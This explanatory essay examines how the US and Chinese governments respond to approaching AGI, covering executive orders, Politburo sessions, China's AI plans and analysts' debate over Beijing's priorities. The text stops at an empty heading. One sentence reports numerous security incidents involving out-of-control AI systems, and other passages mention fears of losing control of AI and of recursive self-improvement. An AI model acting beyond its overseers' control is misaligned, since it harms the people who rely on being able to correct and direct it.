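# How governments respond as artificial general intelligence comes near

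## What it means for a government to take AGI seriously

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and governments rarely define it. Until about ten years ago, mostly computer scientists and philosophers thought about AGI. Presidents, party leaders, finance ministries and intelligence services are now concerned with it too, especially in the United States and China, where the leading developers work.

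In October 2026, US President Donald Trump set up a task force on AI under his Director of National Intelligence. Within days, the leadership of China's Communist Party and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued guidelines for keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable", as VOA (Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster) reported. Steps like these may be preparation for AGI, or they may be ordinary technology policy described in grander terms. Telling the two apart requires clear terms and a standard for judging what governments do.

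### What leaders have to judge

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek, are called frontier laboratories. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model does what its developers want. The weights matter to a government because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help or consent. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight", and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Compute is the chips and computing time needed to train and run models. Chips are much easier to control than a file of weights because they are physical goods that come from a small number of factories, and customs officers can count them.

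Whether AGI is near is a matter of judgement. A model can outdo professionals at one kind of work and fail at another that looks easier, and the people who know most about the newest systems work for companies with a commercial interest in how governments see those systems. Leaders who think AGI is likely will not necessarily do more about it than those who doubt it. A president who puts the chance at one in ten may still find precautions worthwhile, if they impose little burden and the possible loss is large. Another who thinks AGI is almost certain may do nothing, because he expects every restriction to help a rival.

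A government can also act on powerful models without using the concept of AGI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not mention AGI. It uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their skill in cyber operations.

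That choice reflects what had alarmed officials by then. Claude Mythos, the model line that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding flaws in software. By the autumn, the newest models did particular tasks extremely well but were still nowhere near exceeding people at everything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This is a journalist's judgement, not a measurement. The same article mentions numerous security incidents involving out-of-control AI systems, and reports that Anthropic listed existential risk to humanity among the risk factors in its share prospectus. Legislators had begun to look further ahead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help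 to build new models with little human involvement.

Since 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has used "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed Executive Order 14434. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes very little for now. The new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, and the order sets no penalty and gives private parties no new duties. The president's science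 adviser had until late November to propose a separate definition, but only Congress can put one into law.

Readers may mistake the phrase "super intelligence" for a claim about capability. A program that recommends films meets the statutory definition, so it counts as super intelligence in Washington. VOA's report even uses "SI" when it paraphrases the Chinese guidelines.

### Four signs of a serious response

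No official index measures how seriously a state takes advanced AI, but outsiders can observe how much attention leaders give it, how much money and compute the government commits, what control it exercises over models, and how it deals with rival states. Each of these requires a government to give something up.

Time is a head of government's scarcest resource, so who chairs the meetings on AI indicates how much attention it gets. Xi Jinping, China's president and the party's general secretary, chaired the 30 July 2026 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. The meeting called for better AI governance and for deeper work on AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through industry, services and government. But AI took up only two items in a long economic agenda, according to KBC's *CPC leadership charts course for China's economy in second half of 2026* (2026). A meeting about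 AI alone is stronger evidence of attention. The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. At such sessions, experts lecture the leaders and the general secretary sets the line. AI is the only frontier technology to have had two, according to *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. In Washington, the members of the new Super Intelligence Force, a task force, include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

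A state's budget shows whether it is committing money and compute. Order 14409 gives about a dozen offices new work in cyber defence, most of it due within 30 or 60 days, but makes all of it subject to the funds Congress has already provided. It also asks the budget director to find out whether existing grant programmes have money to spare. Even a large budget line would not necessarily show that a state takes AGI seriously, since the state may pay for chips and data centres to help its manufacturers and give no thought to AGI.

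A government's control over models can be judged by what it requires permission for. The United States does not require permission to release a model. Order 14409 offers developers a voluntary framework and states that nothing in the section describing it authorises a mandatory licence. Selling advanced chips to China does require a licence from the Commerce Department, but how strict that requirement is depends on the officials who apply it. According to records cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, although none had shipped by then. China places more requirements on developers at home. Providers there may have to pass security assessments and register their algorithms, according to VOA, but these rules serve censorship as well as technical safety, so they are not clear evidence of concern about AGI.

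The last indicator is what a government tells its rivals. US officials have proposed a channel through which Washington and Beijing would warn each other of serious AI incidents, such as cyberattacks or unexpected behaviour by a model. A state that saw AI as just another export industry would have little reason to propose this. In October 2026, VOA found no detailed agreement. Much diplomatic language is weaker evidence. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's remark that it "attaches importance" to Trump's new name for AI, which did not commit Beijing to any action.

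A government can show all four signs whether it is racing ahead or holding its companies back, so they are evidence that it takes AGI seriously, not that it is cautious. They also don't cover anything a state keeps secret.

The list leaves out speeches because a leader can call AI the contest of the century and then spend nothing, restrict nobody and offer a rival nothing. The speech may be aimed at voters, investors or the rival. On 8 October 2026 Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but Arnold & Porter point out that he named no penalty. In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make his term, "super intelligence", mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator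 plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) adds that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process with a cost-benefit analysis. Trump's remark at the United Nations did turn into an order within a week, so his words have some value as a guide. But they became good evidence only once there was an order to read, and the change it made was to vocabulary. In China a sentence from the general secretary can work as an instruction to ministries, which gives it more weight from the start, but it still has to be checked against what the ministries do.

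### From signal to policy

A government's response tends to pass through five steps. First, an event brings AGI to leaders' attention. Advisers then explain what it means, and agencies dispute what to do and which of them should do it. Finally, someone with authority decides, and officials turn the decision into an order, a licence rule, a budget or a technical standard.

Political scientists have studied the first step for decades as "focusing events". John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), observed that a problem can go unattended for years until a crisis or disaster draws attention to it. He also found that the event is seldom enough by itself. It leads to action when it confirms a worry people already have, somebody has a proposal ready, and the political mood allows it. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents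 in *After Disaster* (1997), defined a focusing event more narrowly as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same moment.

A new AI model does not fit this definition neatly. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and Claude Mythos both alarmed governments, though neither release was itself a disaster. Such a release matters because of what people think it implies about the next model. A laboratory can also brief officials about a model before the public hears of it, which is not possible with an earthquake.

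Advisers matter more with AGI than after a flood, because leaders can see flood damage for themselves. The lecturer at the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI was Zheng Nanning, an engineer known for his part in China's research on self-driving vehicles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. We can't tell from his career what he told the leaders, but a specialist in intelligent vehicles would probably describe the technology differently than the head of a frontier laboratory would.

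Some advisers and officials will present AI as a threat to the nation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, in *Security* (1998), call this process securitisation. A person with standing presents an issue as an existential threat to something people value, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. Until the audience accepts this, the attempt is only what they call a securitising move. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). On this theory, his call is at most a securitising move. Order 14409 is a half-way case because it cites "new national security considerations" but relies on ordinary measures and voluntary cooperation. The same sense of threat can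 justify restraining developers, or removing restraints because a rival is close behind.

Agencies usually argue in private, and drafts are often the only public evidence of their disputes. An earlier draft of Order 14409 gave the government 90 days to examine a new model before its release to trusted partners, while the version Trump signed gives up to 30, according to a Washington Post report cited in GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The change shows that someone wanted a shorter preview and got it, but it doesn't show who.

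Once a government has made a decision, the time it takes to carry it out varies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the order's voluntary framework, 60 days after the signing. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology moved at a similar pace in 2025. Its leaders met on 3 June, less than six weeks after the April study session, to turn Xi's instructions into a plan for industry, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. When VOA examined China's October 2026 guidelines, they contained a direction and 19 measures, but government agencies still had to write the standards and work out enforcement.

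### Who decides in Beijing and Washington

In China, the state carries out the Communist Party's decisions. Xi and the Politburo lead the party, with the Politburo's small Standing Committee as the inner circle. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) places the commission at the level of the Standing Committee, with the authority to make decisions. China Policy, a research firm, says the commission's tasks include reviewing major national science strategies. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang heads the commission, and Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, read his appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as the commission's office.

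Below that level, the State Council and its ministries divide the work. According to the analyst Matt Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, leads AI Plus and plays an important part in compute, while MIIT handles industrial uses and supplies much of the technical work behind regulation. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, clearly led on AI rules when the Carnegie Endowment (2023) examined them, but Carnegie already expected that lead to weaken as regulation moved beyond content.

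American authority is more scattered. The president can direct the executive branch by order, and his staff, chiefly the science adviser, the national security adviser and the national cyber director, decide much of what an order contains. The departments share the rest. Under Order 14409, for example, the Treasury forms a clearinghouse for software flaws with the cyber agencies and industry, the NSA decides which models count as covered, and Commerce is consulted through its standards institute. Commerce has far more power over chips, through export licences.

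Congress controls federal spending, and only Congress could write the licensing requirement that the order does not create. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lau and colleagues note that, within weeks, some incoming committee leaders were trying to protect their own jurisdictions by lobbying against a special House panel on AI.

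## China from AlphaGo to DeepSeek: whether AGI became a goal of the leadership

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Many people considered Lee the best player of the previous decade. In May 2017 Google brought AlphaGo to China, where it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. A last-minute block on live video kept Chinese viewers from watching the match as it happened.

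On 20 July 2017 the State Council published a national strategy for AI up to 2030. An English translation is available as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The State Council set targets for three dates:

| Year | China's intended standing | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
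| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control security |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A fuller body of laws and ethical norms |

A trillion yuan was then worth about 150 billion dollars. In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, Lorand Laskai estimated the Chinese AI industry of 2017 at around 10 billion yuan, so it would have to grow about a hundredfold to reach a trillion by 2030.

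The State Council's targets dealt with output, scientific standing and regulation, and set no date for human-level AI. The closest they came to specifying what machines should be able to do was a 2025 target for breakthroughs in AI with "autonomous learning ability".

### Whether AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment"

AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie in May 2017 is unlikely to have started the Chinese government's push into AI. The government had already made AI one of its science "megaprojects", which bring substantial funding, in February, and the State Council finished its AI plan on 8 July, only about six weeks after the match. Popular accounts nevertheless compare AlphaGo's effect on China to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957 and helped to start the space race. The investor Kai-Fu Lee calls Ke Jie's defeat a "Sputnik moment".

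Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 is a better candidate. Ding (2018) writes in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who advised on the plan called it a Sputnik moment, and that officials immediately reconsidered their AI strategy. In his source, the New York Times report *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*, the professors say the match had a "profound impact" on Chinese politicians, but the comparison with Sputnik is in the reporter's own words and may not have come from them. The claim therefore depends on what two advisers remembered.

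Chinese officials were also planning for AI before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In May 2016 the state planning body and three other agencies issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote it to carry out a 2015 State Council document promoting "Internet Plus", a campaign to spread internet technology through the economy. Ding records that another 2016 plan, for strategic industries, ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks for the central government. Shanghai and Tianjin had their own AI policies.

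Laskai suggests that the 2017 plan also had a bureaucratic motive. Other ministries and the national academies had been steering AI research, and the Ministry of Science and Technology wanted its authority back. The plan gave the ministry a new implementation office.

American policy probably influenced the Chinese plan too. The Obama administration published several reports on the future of AI in late 2016. A New York Times article, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, called the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to them. Elsa Kania, who helped translate the plan, told the newspaper that the American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. Ding also found evidence that Chinese planners used American strategy as a reference point.

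The history of the megaprojects partly supports Kania's view. The government announced fifteen of them in July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, and AI was not among them. It became the sixteenth in February 2017, soon after the American reports. This order proves little by itself, because the Chinese Academy of Engineering needed time to prepare its proposal. But the July list is hard to explain if AlphaGo changed the government's priorities at once. The match is better understood as what Kingdon calls a focusing event. It raised the priority of a subject on which officials already had proposals, and the American reports then gave them a model.

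### A Chinese term with two meanings

Kyle Chan writes in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), an issue of his newsletter High Capacity, that the State Council used the Chinese term for AGI only once in the 2017 plan, in passing. The term comes at the end of the first of eight research topics in a box on basic theory, which is data-driven mathematical models and theories of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Chan translates the term as "AGI", the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) as "general artificial intelligence", and DigiChina's translators as "common AI".

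The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* combines *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary expression for AI, with *tongyong*, which means universal or general-purpose, as in "universal charger". Fynn Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the term is translated into English as "AGI", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context.

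The choice of translation affects what a policy seems to be for. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and answers legal questions is general-purpose AI, even if it falls far short of people at most intellectual work. An official who promotes *tongyong rengong zhineng* may mean such a chatbot or a machine that matches people at nearly everything.

Chinese speakers can remove the ambiguity in the Chinese term for AGI if they want to. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English letters. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined the Chinese term in a 2025 speech as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities". The leadership has not defined the term in its statements on the subject.

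Other passages in the 2017 plan sound more ambitious than the disputed phrase. The State Council wanted AI with "strong generalization capabilities", which means AI that can cope with situations unlike those in its training. It also wanted joint human-machine systems in which learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The research programme therefore included very capable machines, but in a long list that also covered quantum computing, robot ships and virtual reality. The Jamestown article overstates the case when it says the State Council *defined* new-generation AI to include general AI, because the disputed phrase only names a research topic.

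### From Xi's first study session to the Beijing institute

Xi personally took up AI at the Politburo study session of October 2018. He called it "a key strategic lever" in global competition over science and technology. He asked scientists to explore the field's "uncharted zones" and wanted breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. He also wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase the State Council had used in 2017 and officials still use.

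The Jamestown article acknowledges that the published account does not contain the term AGI, but argues that Xi's programme "presupposed AGI ambitions" because he asked for leadership in theory and control of the key technologies across many disciplines. That is possible, but a government that wanted better industrial robots and fewer foreign chips could make the same requests. In 2017 the State Council had claimed that China led the world in voice and visual recognition, both specialised kinds of AI. The quoted passages do not show that Xi was thinking of anything beyond strong national research in AI as it then stood.

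The Chinese state began to support AGI research under that name in 2020, when the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened with backing from the city government and the ministries of science and education. Its partners were Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, had been a leading researcher in computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" that have the core cognitive abilities of humans. This fits the ordinary English sense of AGI, so the translation problem does not arise here.

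BIGAI's existence shows that AGI was an acceptable aim for a state institute, but not how high a priority it was. Neither Jamestown nor Chan gives the institute's budget. A country that supports research on nearly every approach to AI will probably have an institute like BIGAI. Zhu chose a method inspired by the brain, whereas it was the training of ever larger language models that later brought AGI to leaders' attention.

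### The Politburo and the city of Beijing in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In late April 2023, an official account of a Politburo meeting used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* for the first time. Heide translates the sentence as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". It also called for an "innovation ecosystem" and for attention to preventing risks. This was one sentence from a regular meeting, although some later accounts, including Chan's, describe the meeting as a study session on AI. The sentence is therefore weaker evidence of the leaders' attention than the study sessions of 2018 and 2025.

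State newspapers then explained the term. The Economic Daily defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The People's Daily contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which can perform only the task it was built for. Chan concludes from this contrast that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. But the People's Daily article, in his own translation, says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences as people do. Researchers often use "strong AI" for machines with human-like intelligence. On the other hand, the article's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks. This closely resembles the large models that companies were already building. The newspaper's explanation therefore supports both translations, and Chan relies on it too heavily.

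In May 2023, after the Politburo's statement, the Beijing city government issued measures to promote general AI and a plan for industrial partnerships. According to Heide's summary, laboratories in the city were short of good computing resources, so officials planned a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre. It would pool and subsidise capacity, with priority apparently going to teams in the city that were building large models. If Beijing ran short, it would draw on capacity in neighbouring Hebei province and the city of Tianjin. A "data partnership" with nine initial members would supply training material.

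The city also wanted research on reasoning, software agents and alternative routes to general AI. In the passages Jamestown quotes, these routes include embodied AI (AI that learns through a physical body, such as a robot's) and brain-inspired AI. Models able to influence public opinion on a large scale would need a security assessment. Officials also supported work on "intent alignment" (getting a model to do what its users intend), which was already part of safety research at leading Western laboratories.

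Jamestown calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan replies that they hardly differ from ordinary AI policy, since they deal with chips, data, models and applications and contain nothing about a radical change in society. He is mostly right, but the measures also include research into alternative routes to general AI, which a city would not need if it only wanted more chatbots in offices. Heide's reading falls between these positions. He saw a clear shift towards the approach of DeepMind and OpenAI, which were pursuing AGI, but also a shortage of compute that stood in the way.

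Other local governments took up the term. Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition in December 2023 that attracted more than 120 companies, and Anhui co-hosted another with over 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province. Both were "application" competitions, which suggests officials hoped for local businesses more than a breakthrough. National enthusiasm was also fading by then. *China's AI Strategy*, written by Will Rinehart (2025) for the American Enterprise Institute, cites an account of the annual legislative meetings, according to which some delegates called for an AGI moonshot in 2023, but by 2024 most saw AGI as a distant goal with little connection to China's economic problems.

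### DeepSeek and the study session of April 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, on 20 January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning model then on sale, and DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Chinese leaders now had a domestic company that foreigners saw as a serious competitor at the frontier of AI, and its founder talked openly about AGI.

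On the day of the release, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang about the government's annual work report. The report that followed in March repeated the previous year's AI Plus initiative and had passages on the wide use of large models and on phones and computers with AI. *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, an anonymous article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, concludes from the report that if Liang had hoped to win the premier over to AGI, he "came out empty-handed", though nobody outside the meeting knows whether he tried.

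In February Xi met leading private-sector executives, including Liang. The meeting was about the private economy, in which Beijing was trying to restore confidence. Two months later China passed a law that promised private firms stronger protection. Sitting near Xi gave DeepSeek political standing that other companies and local officials would have noticed, but it did not commit the government to DeepSeek's goal of building AGI.

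Xi responded most fully to the new situation on 25 April 2025, at the Politburo's second study session on AI. Such sessions last about two hours, according to ChinaTalk, and outsiders see only the official summary. Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to build a system of AI hardware and software that China could control. He also asked for closer links between AI research and industry. State television used the phrase "maintain an application-oriented approach" in its headline.

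Specialists drew different conclusions in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, was struck by how little had changed since earlier statements. The summary didn't mention generative AI, large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. She thought the choice of Zheng Nanning as lecturer fitted this pattern, because his field was computer vision and pattern recognition. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, inferred that Beijing expects to win its competition with the United States through adoption. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society, thought the leaders regarded falling behind in AI as close to an existential threat, and increasingly believed that Washington meant to reach AGI first and use the advantage against China. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, a US think tank, took policymakers to be "tacitly supportive" of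 AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safeguards.

Toner's observation is the easiest to check, but she added that the leaders might be thinking about newer developments and choosing not to feature them in public. Only Triolo's reading includes the possibility that Xi doubts AGI is near and still funds frontier research, simply because he thinks the Americans believe in it.

Jamestown calls the session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, partly because of Xi's wish to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Chinese phrase it quotes, *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*, means roughly to get in early and gain an advantage. It has no word for "decisive", which in English suggests a single prize that one side wins permanently. Without that word, Xi's sentence could apply equally to other industries, such as electric cars.

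The summary did include a new warning about AI's dangers. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, noted that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, though Xi did not specify them. Xi went further in Shanghai in July 2026, when he publicly referred to losing control of AI, as Rebecca Arcesati points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Few people would worry about losing control of a program that inspects factory parts, so the remark suggests he had more capable systems in mind. Arcesati warns, though, that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

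### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on AI Plus. In Chinese practice, "opinions" are instructions that ministries and provinces must turn into their own plans. The document covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The State Council aims for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have adopted new intelligent devices and software agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 it aims for China to have entered a new stage, with an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

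The two percentages measure how widely people and firms use AI, and a country could meet both with the models of 2025, though Jamestown describes them as "AGI-linked targets". Chan points out that the document makes no direct reference to AGI. It does make large claims, including that AI will bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces, and it encourages companies to build themselves around AI from the start. The State Council plainly expected AI to change the economy deeply by being used everywhere.

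Jamestown's reading of the industry ministry's June 2025 meeting has a similar problem. Officials there discussed *tongyong da moxing*, general-purpose large models, alongside models for particular industries. Jamestown concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system" of industrial strategy. But general-purpose large models are products that a factory can buy. They might one day develop into AGI, but the ministry did not set that as their purpose.

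AGI first appeared in a top-level national plan in March 2026. The 15th Five-Year Plan sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, and officials use it to decide budgets and judge performance. One sentence encourages innovation in multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and ends with an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This translation comes from *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an internet forum, whose anonymous author complained that AGI had received less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

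Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The same Chinese term appeared in 2017, so this claim holds only if the term meant something else then or the earlier use does not count. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from a newsletter on AI safety in China, calls the phrase about exploring paths to AGI the plan's "most novel addition" but judges the wording deliberately cautious. The wording implies that nobody yet knows which path will work or how long it will take. The plan also supports specialised industrial models, robotics and several other techniques, so Beijing is not relying solely on larger language models.

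Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the phrase appears in the five-year plan but not in the premier's work report for 2026, which sets tasks for a single year. She takes this to mean that AGI is a worthwhile long-term subject but not an urgent one. She prefers to translate the phrase as "general-purpose AI", but her argument about timing doesn't depend on the translation.

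The status of AI as a whole rose much more sharply. In the same forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The safety newsletter counted 30, presumably by another method, but either figure is a large increase. Triolo calls AI the "organizing logic" of the new industrial policy. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, nevertheless called the central government's tone "remarkably subdued" compared with the success of Chinese models. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the planners wrote a great deal about AI but mostly discussed chips, data, computing networks, industrial uses, jobs and safety.

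When the head of the state planning body presented the goals in March, he cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure the State Council had set in 2017. Language models had transformed the field since then, but the government still measured success by output.

### The case that Beijing seeks AGI, and the case against

Jamestown's central argument is that the party pursues both AGI and adoption because each supports the other, and that outsiders have invented the choice between them. In its account, adoption brings growth, revenue and political legitimacy, and frontier research gives China capabilities that no foreign government can cut off. Beijing connects the two through the new national system, in which it directs state bodies, firms and universities together. The state provides computing centres, research programmes and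 standards, and companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. On this view, even long policy documents about AI in factories and hospitals would not show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

The article shows persuasively that national and local governments supported general AI research well before DeepSeek became famous. The Five-Year Plan, published five months after the article, partly bears out its prediction that AGI would become more prominent in official texts. The article's claim that AGI is a "top-priority project" is much less persuasive, because it counts general-purpose models, agents and adoption targets as parts of an AGI programme. By that standard, it is hard to imagine any ambitious Chinese AI policy that would count against the claim. The article also treats remarks by Alibaba's Eddie Wu about superintelligence as evidence of party-state thinking, but Wu runs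 a company with shareholders and a cloud business to promote, and no national text repeats his timetable.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Loke took the opposite position in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw today's methods as a promising step but probably not a sufficient one. Top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. They wanted a way out of an economic model built on cheap exports, and AI adoption offered one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a crash programme comparable to the Manhattan Project.

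Rinehart had reached a similar view in May 2025 from the study session and the legislative meetings. Loke also contributed to the DigiChina forum on the April session, so her two analyses are not two independent confirmations.

Chan asks why Chinese leaders would differ so much from American ones, and from their own entrepreneurs. He observes that even Chinese executives who talk about AGI rarely predict it within a year or two, or claim that the first country to reach it will dominate the rest. At a Beijing conference in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the internet company Tencent, argued that once others have shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. If leaders share this view, they lose little by letting American companies pay for the first attempt. Relying on it would be a serious mistake if AGI arrived suddenly and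 its owner used it to stay ahead.

Chan also thinks that Beijing regards AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and AI Plus resembles the 2015 Internet Plus campaign in name and method. But Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, published by the German research institute MERICS, that for Beijing AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology".

The case that adoption is the priority depends heavily on what official texts leave out. This is a weakness, because official summaries are short and carefully edited and can omit what the leaders discussed. Chan answers that Beijing does not seem to be hiding the subject, since state institutes have AGI in their names and executives talk about it freely. That makes a policy of silence unlikely, although a government can allow open talk about a technology and still keep one project secret. Chan's article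 appeared in February 2026, a month before the Five-Year Plan, so his claim that officials rarely use the term needs updating. But the plan's brief wording gives little reason to abandon his conclusion about priorities.

The texts up to March 2026 fit the adoption-first reading better. The leadership had set percentage targets and dates for AI adoption and given it a named national campaign. AGI had received a few research institutes, some local programmes, one sentence in 2023 and, in 2026, an instruction to explore it. These steps show some interest in AGI, and Jamestown is right that Beijing wants Chinese firms at the frontier and under its authority. But a government can want that without believing that AGI is close or organising its policy around it.

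### Evidence that could settle the question

Chan proposes watching what Beijing does with chips, models and computing centres. He argues that a government rushing to build AGI would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, whereas Beijing has limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. This is good evidence that Beijing is not rushing, but the leadership could still be pursuing AGI more slowly. If it expected AGI in fifteen years and feared an American embargo, it would also want a strong domestic chip industry.

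China's treatment of AI models is harder to interpret. Chan expects a racing state to stop its companies from publishing weights, so that rivals could not use them. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models in the summer of 2026, even as press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions could come from a race for AGI, but Arcesati notes in the DigiChina forum that they could equally come from worry about safety or about know-how leaking abroad.

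How officials divide scarce compute would be better evidence of whether AGI is a goal. Adoption and frontier research can reinforce each other, as Jamestown claims, while there is enough compute for both. When chips are short, someone has to decide which gets priority, because a cluster that spends months training one very large model cannot serve factories, hospitals and small firms during that time. In the Five-Year Plan, the government mostly favoured wide access. It wants cheaper computing for small and medium-sized firms, and a national network that sends work to underused data centres. It also wants to "explore" building extremely large computing clusters, which could serve either purpose. As of February 2026, Chan saw no sign of the state taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent.

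If Beijing reserved its best computing clusters for one or two laboratories to train general models and made industrial users wait, that would be strong evidence against the view that it puts adoption first. If the large clusters opened and officials rented them out according to industrial demand, it would be hard to keep calling AGI a top priority. A target date for reaching a given level of AI ability would be just as informative. The State Council has set targets for the share of users who should have adopted intelligent devices and agents by 2027 and 2030, but it has not set a year by which a Chinese system should be able to do the work of a scientist or an engineer.

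## What the Chinese state gives its AI industry

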